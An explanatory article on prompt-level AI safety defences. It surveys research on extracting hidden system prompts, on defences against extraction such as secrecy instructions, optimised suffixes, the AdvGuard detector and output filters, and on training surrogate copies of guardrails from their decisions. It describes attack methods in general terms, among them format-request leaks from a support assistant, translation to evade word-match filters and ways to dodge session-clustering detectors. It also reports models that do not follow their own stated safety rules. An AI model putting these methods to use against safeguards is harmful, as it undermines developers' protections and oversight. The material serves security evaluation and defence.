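# Safety rubrics and classifier instructions in prompts: can attackers extract, copy or get around them?

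## What is a prompt-level safety defence?

A prompt-level safety defence is a safeguard written as instructions in a language model's input. The developer doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model writes) or add new software. For example, a company that runs a chatbot for schools can start every conversation with an instruction not to do students' assignments, and the model will mostly comply.

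Many AI products rely on text of this kind. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected the instructions behind assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, two services where people share chatbots they have made, and found an average of 5.1 rules per assistant. They counted only rules with a clear pass or fail, such as an order to answer in English, and excluded those without one, such as an order to be funny. Because such a safeguard is text, outsiders may be able to read or copy it, or to write a message that stops the model from following it.

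### How a chat model receives its input

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replies by continuing that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Before each reply, software builds this sequence by joining the system prompt (the developer's text, which users normally do not see), the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any retrieved material, such as a web page. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the separate messages on the screen are a convenience of the interface.

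The software places role markers between the pieces. These are special tokens that show where a message starts and ends and who it came from. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format (2025) documents the layout for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Each message has an opening marker, a header with the role, a marker where the content begins, the content and a closing marker. The format has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message holds basic settings such as the date, and the developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. When the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, the software adds the tool's answer to the sequence as another message and runs the model again on the whole sequence.

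The markers work because the model was trained with them. Hugging Face describes two models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Role markers are labels, and nothing in the sequence itself enforces a separation between a developer's rule and a stranger's web page.

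Developers want some messages to outrank others. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) puts its own fixed rules first, then system messages, then developers, then users. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. But this ranking describes intended behaviour. It is "not directly programmed but learned", as Mu and colleagues put it, so both accidents and deliberate manipulation can upset it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted strangers, and they proposed training models to tell the two apart.

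That training has helped. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts. In each one, a message sets a rule, such as answering only yes or no, a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break it, and a short program checks the reply. On the company's internal test of conflicts between system and user messages, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 out of 1. On conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 0.86. The trained model still sometimes fails to follow the ranking, whereas an operating system uses a check in code to keep ordinary users out of an administrator's files.

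### One rule in two places

Suppose a company offers a homework assistant. It may explain a topic and help a student outline an essay, but it must not write the finished essay. The company can put this rule in the system prompt of the model that talks to the student:

> You help school students with their homework. Explain ideas, ask questions and help students plan an outline. Do not write a finished essay, or whole paragraphs that a student could hand in.

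The answering model must now help the student and hold back the essay in the same reply. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a real product that worked this way, a tutoring mode for ChatGPT that ran on "custom system instructions" the company had written with teachers and other education experts. OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could learn quickly from students' feedback, and it planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later.

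The company can also give the rule to a second model, a prompted classifier, whose only job is to label text. Here the rule takes the form of a safety rubric, a written list of criteria:

> Label a reply "not allowed" if it contains continuous prose that a student could hand in as an essay or part of one. Label it "allowed" if it explains a topic, proposes an outline or comments on the student's own draft.

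The classifier takes the rubric and the reply and outputs a label. Ordinary software then acts on the label, for example by showing the reply to the student or withholding it. The company can have the classifier check the student's request, the assistant's reply or both. Some developers use a general model as the classifier, while others use models built for the purpose, such as the two policy-reading models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

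A separate classifier has the advantage of not also having to help the user. But it still receives its rubric and the text under review in one sequence of tokens, so it can still mistake an attacker's text for instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that detection models of this sort can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

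### Trained classifiers and software limits

Before models could apply a written policy, developers mostly trained classifiers on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI points out, and has to infer it from what the examples in each group have in common. For the homework assistant, teachers would sort several thousand replies into finished essays and acceptable help. If nearly all the essays were long, the classifier might treat length as a sign of cheating, although nobody wrote that rule. If the company later decided to permit model essays in language classes, it would have to relabel examples and train the classifier again, whereas it could update a rubric by adding a sentence.

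Unlike these defences, a limit in ordinary software does not depend on how a model reads a rule. For example, OpenAI lets developers set a maximum number of tokens for a reply. The application holds that setting, and the model cannot change it. A cap of 150 words would stop the homework assistant from producing a long essay in one reply, whatever the student typed. It would also cut off a good explanation at word 150, and it would not prevent an essay spread over several replies.

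OpenAI's harmony guide makes the same distinction for output formats. Describing the wanted format in the prompt will "only influence the model's behavior"; to guarantee the format, the developer has to enforce a formal grammar in software while the model generates its tokens. ChatGPT now has both kinds of control. The autumn 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* says that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer when it should be guiding the user. By contrast, a parent sets quiet hours in the account's controls, a linked teenager cannot use ChatGPT during them, and nothing anyone types in a conversation changes the schedule.

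Software can be this strict because it checks simple things, such as a clock or a word count. No one has a short program that can tell whether an essay is finished. Most safety rules depend on what a text means, so applying them takes a model.

### Why developers write safety rules as text

The most obvious reason to put safety rules in a prompt is that developers can change them quickly. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the next conversation uses the new text. OpenAI similarly recommends written policies for classifiers when a harm is new or still changing, because the policy must keep up.

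A written policy also needs no labelled data. A company launching a homework assistant won't have several thousand labelled replies, but it can describe in two sentences what counts as a finished essay. This approach sacrifices some accuracy and takes a good deal of computing. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its models that work from a written policy.

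Written rules are also easier to audit. A teacher, lawyer or regulator can read a rule and object to it, which nobody can do with a table of weights. Some policy-reading classifiers write out their reasoning beside each label, so a reviewer can see where a judgement went wrong.

A cautious auditor might not rely too heavily on the prompt's text, since it shows what the developer asked for but not how often the model complies. Mu and colleagues measured compliance without an attacker. They added between one and twenty simple if-then rules to the prompt of a real adventure game, then sent messages that should trigger them. As the number of rules grew, the pass rates of all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero. An auditor who had read the twenty rules and found them sensible would have misjudged how the product behaved. Those models are old by now, and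 newer ones may well cope better.

### What an attacker may want

Here, an attacker is anyone who works against the developer's intentions, from a bored student to a rival firm. It helps to distinguish four aims an attacker may have.

One attack on a prompt-level safety defence is prompt extraction, which means recovering the wording, or just the meaning, of a hidden system prompt by interacting with the system. NIST notes that developers may regard their prompts as commercial secrets and that the instructions may also matter for security.

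Another is to imitate the safeguard's decisions. An attacker who observes enough inputs and outputs may be able to train a surrogate, a model that reproduces the original's decisions. The surrogate could match the homework classifier's decisions on nearly every reply without containing any of its rubric's text. NIST uses the term "model extraction" for the more intrusive attack of learning about the model's architecture and parameters.

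Attackers' most discussed aim is to get past the safeguard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of attack by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, as when the student gets the assistant to write the essay. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. For example, the student asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant starts recommending an essay-selling service. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly, calling a user's own attempt to override the system prompt "direct" and the web-page case "indirect". It traces both to the same flaw, that data and instructions reach the model through one channel, and compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command.

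Finally, someone may want to use the safeguard for another purpose. The essay-selling service could check its own products against the rubric's description of a finished essay. A well-meaning developer might also borrow the rubric for laboratory reports, where "continuous prose that a student could hand in" is the wrong criterion.

These aims are separate in practice. A student can get an essay without learning how the rule was worded, and a rival can read the entire prompt with no interest in breaking it. Showing that people can extract system prompts therefore does not prove that they can defeat them.

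### Levels of access

How much an attacker can do also depends on what the system lets them see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Outputs only.** The attacker can send any input and sees the final text or label. The student using the homework assistant is in this position, and if a classifier works behind the scenes, may learn only that a reply was blocked.
- **Outputs with scores.** The attacker also sees the probabilities behind the result. A label of "allowed" at 51 per cent marks a reply close to the line; the same label at 99 per cent does not.
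- **Full weights.** The attacker has the model itself, can observe its internal states, and can calculate how small changes to an input would move the output.

An attacker can have access to a model without knowing its prompt, and vice versa. Anyone can download an open-weight classifier, but the download does not include the rubric that a particular company has written for it. A leaked system prompt does not include the model's weights. An experiment in which the attacker has only one of these addresses a narrower question than one in which the attacker has both, so its headline should be narrower.

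### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must do no damage if the enemy obtains it. Cryptographers now say that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Under this principle, designers may keep a design secret, but they should work as if the enemy already had it, because a key is short and easy to replace, while replacing a whole design is slow and expensive.

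A prompt-level defence doesn't fit this scheme neatly because it has no key. The homework assistant's rule is part of the mechanism. The company can reword the rule more easily than the owner of a compromised cipher machine could change the machine, but a new wording with the same meaning still has to stop the same essays.

Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to language models by assuming an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, a test of the homework assistant should begin by showing the student the rule. Hidden wording may still slow an attacker down, but a developer can hardly count on it staying hidden. Mu and colleagues, for example, took many of the prompts for their training data from two public collections of prompts that other people had extracted.

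## Can hidden safety instructions be extracted, and can they be kept secret?

Some developers publish their system prompts, so attackers don't need to extract them. Anthropic posts current and past prompts for its Claude chat apps, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in September that it doesn't do so for its programming tool Claude Code or for Claude Cowork. xAI posts prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub.

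A published prompt may differ from the one in use. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed some lines in Grok's system prompt. Willison found that one of those lines never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. The company was updating its GitHub page by hand, so it could change the prompt in use without publishing the change.

A prompt is easier to get when it passes through the user's own computer. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, and Willison read its prompt in October 2025 by intercepting it. The homework assistant's prompt is harder to get because it stays on the company's server and the student sees only the replies.

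### Texts that outsiders post

People also post texts they say they extracted. In November 2026, on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted a text on GitHub and presented it as the model's complete system prompt. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave its length as 953,659 characters, compared with 31,881 in the version Anthropic published the same day.

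Anthropic published the short text itself, but 凤凰网 cites no confirmation from the company that the long one is authentic. The thirtyfold difference in length comes mostly from tool descriptions and manuals. By the site's count, about 330,000 characters describe 128 tools, 428,000 are manuals for 44 skills, such as editing Word files, and 196,000 deal with behaviour, memory and safety. The site also traces the long text to Claude Code, for which Anthropic publishes no prompt, so the two versions may belong to different products.

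People still work from unofficial copies of system prompts. For example, *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) links to an outsider's copy on GitHub, although Anthropic had published its own version.

An outsider can get some evidence that an extracted prompt is real by asking for it more than once. Willison asked ChatGPT in several ways for the instructions behind study mode, its tutoring feature, and got the same text each time. He concluded that he probably had the real prompt, because a model is unlikely to invent the same page twice.

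GPT-5 was harder. Willison called it through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. It could give the day's date although he hadn't supplied it, so some hidden text was reaching the model. Another user posted what he said was that text. Willison couldn't reproduce it, but he thought it was probably genuine because a distinctive phrase in it had turned up in earlier leaks. He couldn't tell whether a fragment from Grok 4 Heavy came from that model's own prompt or from a web search that had found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

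### Recovering a prompt word for word

The clearest evidence of extraction comes from tests that count only exact copies. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied Poe, a platform where developers can keep their chatbots' prompts confidential. Of 7,165 chatbots there, 55% had confidential prompts. The researchers tuned their attack messages on a model of their own, then sent them to 50 real Poe chatbots and saw only the replies. They recovered the exact prompt from 68% of these chatbots, compared with 20% using handwritten messages from earlier research.

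Nobody can guess someone else's prompt word for word, so those chatbots must have disclosed their instructions. But the result is from 2024, and many newer models have had more training in resisting such requests.

Exact matching also misses some successful attacks. A student who learns that the homework assistant won't write whole paragraphs knows the rule, even without its exact wording, but an exact-match test would count this as a failed attack. To count paraphrases, researchers need a measure of similarity in meaning, and such measures are much easier to misread.

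### How JustAsk measures success

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest recent claim, reporting success on all 41 commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They built JustAsk, an AI agent that questions other models about their instructions. The agent saw only text replies and had up to 20 attempts per model. It chose among 28 techniques that the researchers had written in advance, favouring those that had worked while still trying those it had used less.

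For most of these models the researchers had no original prompt to compare with, so they measured whether a model's answers agreed with each other. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (3,072 of them in this case) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

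The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. A similarity of 0.7 does not mean that the attacker has recovered 70% of the prompt. Two texts on the same subject can score high even if they differ on the one detail that matters.

Zheng and colleagues computed this similarity in two ways. Self-consistency compares answers that the same technique produced on different attempts, and cross-consistency compares answers from different techniques. They averaged the two to get a consistency score, and called an extraction successful if the score was at least 0.7.

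The success rate depends heavily on this threshold. It is 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. The lowest-scoring model had 0.715, so the 100% success rate depends on a threshold set just below that score. The paper also reports its data inconsistently. The full results list both kinds of consistency for every model, but according to the caption, the researchers recorded self-consistency for only two models and cross-consistency for 32.

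The researchers also sorted the recovered texts by quality:

- **Verbatim:** 2%, or one model of the 41.
- **Detailed:** 29%, with specific rules and an order of priority among them.
- **Generic:** 68%, with little more than the model's name and a commitment to being helpful, harmless and honest.

The only verbatim recovery came from Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt xAI had already published. An attacker could have guessed almost everything in the largest group. *Just Ask* nevertheless states, in its lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, that its agent "recovered the hidden instructions nearly every time".

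### Checks against known prompts

The researchers had an original to compare against for a few targets. Their text for Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to xAI's published prompt, and their text for one component of Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had obtained by taking apart the downloadable program. They also tested two programming tools with public source code, scoring 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI.

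The source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026, two months after the researchers had extracted its prompts, which allowed a further check of their texts. The project's website, JustAsk (2026), reports that the texts matched the source at 85–95% accuracy. But one text lacked two entire sections and another contained details that were not in the source, errors that an attacker could not have known about without the source.

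These checks show that the method can recover real prompt content. But Grok discloses its prompt readily, and Claude Code disclosed its own on a simple request, so the checks are weaker evidence that the method works on prompts developers have tried to hide.

In tests with known prompts, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the consistency score and the extracted prompt's similarity to the original. They take this as proof that high consistency indicates accurate extraction. The correlation supports the score for models that have a prompt, but it doesn't show what the score means for a model that has none.

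### Is there a hidden prompt at all?

Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' APIs. Companies that build products on an API normally write their own system prompts, so a request that doesn't include one may reach the model without any. The model can still answer questions about its instructions, because it learned in training how an assistant of its kind behaves. It may then give consistent descriptions of its training.

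In the paper's worked example, two answers each name a developer, list helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as principles, and mention refusing harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, well above the threshold, and the researchers present this as a successful extraction. But almost any modern chatbot could produce both answers without a system prompt.

Some of the results fit this explanation better than the researchers' own. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and a developer is unlikely to write a prompt that says a rival made its model. Zheng and colleagues themselves attribute these errors to training data that contained other models' outputs. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named three different developers depending on the technique, yet it passed with a consistency score of 0.770. Claude Opus 4.5 also passed, with a score of 0.874, although it described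 its principles but denied having a verbatim document to share.

Some bare requests arrive with hidden text, as GPT-5's knowledge of the date shows. Some of the 41 models probably had a short prompt and others none, but the study can't separate the two groups. According to its limitations section, consistency measures "agreement across attempts rather than accuracy" when there is no known original. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of full or near-complete recovery.

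Models can readily produce detailed safety policies that are not in their prompts. In a separate audit, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their safety rules for 45 categories of harm. The system message included an instruction to describe their policy precisely, but not the policy itself. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each produced a testable rule for every category. OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 32, and its answers on the other 13 (29%) were too vague to test.

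Mittal then tested whether the models followed these rules. Each model responded to thousands of requests in fresh conversations, giving 47,496 observations in all. Some requests were clearly harmful, and others were harmless but looked alarming. If a model's stated rule was to always refuse requests in some category, each harmful request it answered in that category counted against it. The consistency score is the share of scorable cases in which the model's behaviour matched its stated rule.

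| Model | Categories with a claim of absolute refusal | Behaviour matched the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0.245 |

DeepSeek's stated rules required absolute refusal in three-quarters of the categories, but it refused only 66% of the plainly harmful requests and 14% of reworded versions. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the four models tested and also the judge that classified all the rules. However, the judging alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

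A confident list of rules from a model is therefore weak evidence of what its prompt contains and of what it will do. An attacker who "extracted" Llama's safety policy by asking for it would have got a poor guide to Llama's behaviour.

### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

The easiest way to try to keep a system prompt secret is to add a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. Whether this works depends heavily on the model and on what researchers count as a leak.

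Zheng and colleagues tested such a sentence on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, this time with prompts they had installed themselves. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) used three fixed types of attack message and counted a leak only if the similarity to the original was at least 0.9. In *PSM*, Jawad and Brunel (2025) ran several fixed collections of attack messages, including one of 59, and had another model judge whether each reply contained a faithful paraphrase of the prompt.

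| Test of a plain instruction | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues: GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | 29–99% leaked | 0% leaked |
| Das and colleagues: Gemma-2 | 68–89% leaked | 65–75% leaked |
| Jawad and Brunel: three small OpenAI models, 59 messages | 27–59% leaked | 11–51% leaked |
| Zheng and colleagues: four frontier models | similarity 0.719 | similarity 0.676 |

The last row shows a reduction of only 6.0%, whereas the first row alone would suggest that a single sentence solves the problem. The results differ partly because of how extraction is measured. If a model stops reciting its prompt but still describes it in general terms, the attack no longer counts as a success under a 0.9 threshold, but average similarity barely changes. The attacks also differ, since Das and colleagues sent fixed messages, while JustAsk chooses its next technique based on what has worked so far.

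With the instruction in place, Das and colleagues report identical success rates for all three types of attack for each model and set of prompts. Three separate tests would be unlikely to agree so perfectly, so the 0% may rest on less testing than it appears to.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a longer instruction of about 2,500 characters, which listed the types of techniques their agent used and told the model how to respond to them. Average similarity fell to 0.587, which is 18.4% below the unprotected level. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's techniques in advance may get less protection.

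In another respect, the test may understate the protection. The researchers built its prompts from their earlier extractions, so the prompts described each model's identity and general principles. A model that revealed nothing from its prompt could still get a high extraction score by describing itself from training. Measuring how much of the 0.587 is leakage would require questioning the same models without the prompts and subtracting the score they get anyway. The paper reports no such baseline, so it can't conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information just because every score stayed above 0.5.

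### Searching for a better instruction

Jawad and Brunel let a computer search for the wording. In their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, a language model writes five candidate texts to append to the system prompt. Software tests each candidate, shows the best ones and their scores to the language model, and asks for five better ones. This continues for up to ten rounds. If *P* is the original prompt and *S* the added text, the search tries to solve:

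minimise *L*(*P* + *S*), subject to *U*(*P* + *S*) ≥ 0.9

*L* measures leakage. For each of 50 attack messages, the software finds the longest sequence of words from the prompt that reappears in the same order in the reply, and divides its length by the length of the prompt. *L* is roughly the worst result across the 50. *U* measures usefulness by comparing the model's replies to ordinary questions with reference answers, before and after the addition. Without the condition on *U*, the search might choose text that makes the model refuse everything.

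The researchers tested the result on GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini with 60 system prompts and attack messages that had not been used in the search, a fairer test than reusing the original 50. The added texts clearly beat the plain instruction on the collection of 59 messages for one set of prompts, where leakage fell from 42% to 8% on GPT-5-mini, from 59% to 5% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 27% to 4% on GPT-4o-mini.

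But these percentages are averages over attack messages, and an attacker needs only one message that works. If each of the 59 messages had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would succeed about 95% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real messages aren't independent and the same few weak prompts may account for most of the leaks. The search aimed at the worst case, and the results would have been more informative if they had included it too.

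No one designed a new attack against the added texts, either. All the messages existed beforehand and did not change in response to the model's replies. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack "is not guaranteed", and they leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

### Detecting an extraction attempt

A developer can also screen messages before they reach the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a detector that uses only the user's messages, not the system prompt or the replies.

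AdvGuard first uses a trained classifier to judge each message by itself and block obvious requests for the prompt. To find patterns across a session, it also compares each new message with the earlier ones, again by embedding similarity, and links it to the closest one if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rephrasing one request creates a growing cluster of linked messages, while a student who asks about photosynthesis and then about the French Revolution creates few links. Once a cluster has at least 30 messages and the total strength of its links is unusually high, a second trained model examines how the messages are linked and decides whether to block the session.

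The researchers tested AdvGuard on a mix of attack messages from four published methods and ordinary messages, with nine ordinary messages for each attack. It caught 91–100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. They then placed it between four open models (GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) and two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent. LeakAgent is a program trained by trial and error to extract private text. The attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73–95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard.

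This is a stronger test than a fixed list of messages because the attacks could adapt to refusals. But they were not designed to get past AdvGuard. An attacker who knew how it worked might vary the messages enough that they didn't form a cluster, or spread them over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues did not study attacks that use several accounts, and they acknowledge that very short sessions may escape detection.

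Short sessions are a serious gap in AdvGuard's defense, which needs 30 related messages. JustAsk allowed at most 20 attempts per model, and 33 of its 41 targets answered a single request to describe themselves. Against such an attack, the only defense left could be the classifier that judges messages one at a time. That classifier caught at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests but only 69% in another.

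False alarms may also be a bigger problem in practice than in the experiment, where a tenth of all messages were attacks. Suppose the homework assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are extraction attempts. At the highest error rate in the study, a detector that caught all ten would still flag about 340 innocent messages, or 34 for each real attempt. In most of the tests the error rate was below 1%, so there would be fewer than 100 false alarms a day.

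### Guarding questions and guarding answers

All the measures so far depend on the model, or a detector in front of it, recognising that a request is suspicious. A recent security test shows what can happen when a request doesn't look suspicious.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes an attack by the security firm Quarkslab on a customer's support assistant. The customer had commissioned the test, and the assistant was not yet in public use. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself, and all failed. The testers then asked instead for its answers in a particular data format. After one more failure, the assistant began to output internal data.

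The assistant never leaked its system prompt in more than 200 attempts, so its defence succeeded completely by the usual measure of prompt extraction. But it disclosed which tools it used and how it called them, internal procedures meant for support staff, and the output of its safety classifier. Its instructions were to refuse questions about itself, which did not cover requests for a particular format.

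This is one case, and El Yadini does not know which model the customer used. To protect confidentiality, he demonstrates the attack on an imitation, a GPT-4.1-mini support assistant for a fictional health insurer. He notes that the imitation shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds.

In a larger experiment, *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) found the same weakness in system prompts. They wrote 80 sets of instructions containing confidential details and kept the 46 that seven models protected against direct requests. When they presented the request as a formatting task using one common file format, between 50% and 96% of these instructions leaked, depending on the model. The models were mostly small or old, and the researchers counted even a fragment or a paraphrase as a leak, so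 these rates overstate how often an attacker would obtain a whole prompt.

Sahu and colleagues then had a reasoning model rewrite the instructions as explicit rules that put confidentiality above any other request. This helped some models far more than others. Leakage for the same file format fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 89% to 54% on Llama-3-8B. A better-worded rule can cover more kinds of request, but the model still has to recognise that a request falls under the rule.

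Checking the reply avoids this difficulty, because the check looks for secret content regardless of how the attacker phrased the request. The simplest check blocks any reply that repeats a run of words from the system prompt. Jawad and Brunel tested a filter that looked for runs of five words. On GPT-4.1-mini, it cut leakage from 59% to 3% on one set of prompts. When the attack messages also demanded a particular language, however, the filter cut leakage only from 59% to 48%, since a translation shares few five-word runs with the original. Hui and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can get past such filters by obtaining the prompt in an altered form and then reversing the alteration.

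A more elaborate filter can catch leaks that don't repeat the prompt word for word. PromptKeeper uses a statistical test on the model's output probabilities to judge whether a reply reveals the prompt. If the test finds that it does, the model generates a new reply with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. When Nayan and colleagues compared PromptKeeper with AdvGuard, both held exact recovery of the prompt to 1% at most. But PromptKeeper needs access to the protected prompt and the model's output probabilities, and a developer who uses a model through an API may not be able to get those probabilities.

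El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. Ordinary software could do much of this filtering for the data in the Quarkslab case. Students and insurance customers never need to see a tool call or a classifier's label, so the application can pass on only the answer. A system prompt is harder to filter because the model has to use it in every reply, and a helpful explanation of what the assistant can't do may reveal part of a rule.

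The leaked classifier output could be more useful to an attacker than the prompt would have been. An attacker who normally sees only a refusal could see how the safeguard judged each message and use those judgements to train a copy of it.

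## Can a safeguard be copied from its decisions alone?

Users can see a safeguard's decisions even when the developer hides its rubric. When a student asks the homework assistant for an essay, whether they get one shows how the rule applies to that request. An attacker who records the outcomes of a few thousand requests has a training set labelled by the safeguard, similar to the ones developers use to train classifiers.

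An attacker who has collected a safeguard's decisions can train a surrogate model to imitate them. How much of the safeguard the surrogate reproduces depends on what it has learned from those decisions.

### Matching decisions and recovering the rule

A simple way to test a surrogate is to give it and the original the same new messages and count how often they agree:

agreement = (messages that get the same label from both) / (all messages tested)

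A surrogate can score well on this measure without having learned the rule. Like a trained classifier, it may have learned to rely on length instead, in which case it would pass a finished essay of 150 words.

Agreement also looks high when refusals are rare. If the classifier allows 95% of replies, a "copy" that allows everything agrees with it 95% of the time. Many researchers therefore report the F1 score. If *B* is the number of messages that both refuse, *C* the number that only the copy refuses, and *O* the number that only the original refuses, then:

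F1 = *B* / (*B* + ½(*C* + *O*))

The copy that allows everything has an F1 score of 0, and a perfect copy has a score of 1.

An attacker who sees only a safeguard's decisions might try to work out the written rule behind them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried something similar in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, using people's choices between pairs of texts. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices, and the researchers kept those that best reproduced them. On 30 artificial pairs that followed three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the method often found principles close to those rules. Real human judgements are messier, and the researchers describe any such list of principles as a "lossy" and non-unique summary of the data.

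Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that lists of principles with substantially different content could reproduce the same choices equally well. The same list could also lead to different decisions, depending on how it was applied. A language model and a simple majority vote using the same principles agreed only 73% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Different language models agreed on which text a given principle favoured in 73% of cases, compared with 81% when one model repeated the exercise.

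Good agreement with a safeguard's decisions therefore doesn't prove that an attacker has its rubric, and an attacker who has the rubric may get different decisions from another model. The gap may be smaller for safety rules, which are often more specific than principles about which of two answers people prefer.

### Copying a model that judges text

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained a classifier to predict from a question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. The classifier was right for 76% of 985 test questions.

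More recent work has copied AI judges, which are general models that score or rank other models' answers. These judges resemble prompted classifiers because both apply written criteria to a text. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes copying judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from their final judgements alone. The best copies matched 73.3% of the judges' scores for single answers, 87.0% of their choices between two answers and 71.6% of their rankings of longer lists.

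These results make it plausible that an attacker could copy a prompted classifier too. But the judges rated the general quality of answers, and users could supply the criteria themselves. The study did not test whether an attacker can reproduce decisions that depend on an unusual rule in a hidden rubric.

### The attempt on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried to copy the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, all commercial systems. Like ordinary customers, they could send messages and read the final text, but could not see weights, rules or probabilities. The model they used as the copy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API costs.

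The 92% rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. It doesn't measure how much of each guardrail's rules the surrogate recovered, which the researchers could not have checked because they had no access to the rules. A copy of the homework classifier might give the same answers as the original on questions about honesty and fairness but lack its rule for what counts as a finished essay.

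Chat models from different companies may also give similar answers to such questions without any copying. The researchers did not report how well the Llama model matched each system before training, which is needed to rule this out.

Another test is closer to what a safeguard does. They gave each commercial system and its surrogate the same jailbreak and prompt-injection messages, and had other models rate how harmful the replies were. The table shows the ratings from Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. Lower scores mean safer replies.

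| System | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: copy | Injections: original | Injections: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. The copy of Qwen3 did barely better than a copy made with an older extraction method, which scored 0.301. On prompt injections, the copies' scores were much closer to the originals', and when GPT-4o was the rater, all three copies scored slightly lower than the originals. So whether the copying worked depends a good deal on the type of message and the rater.

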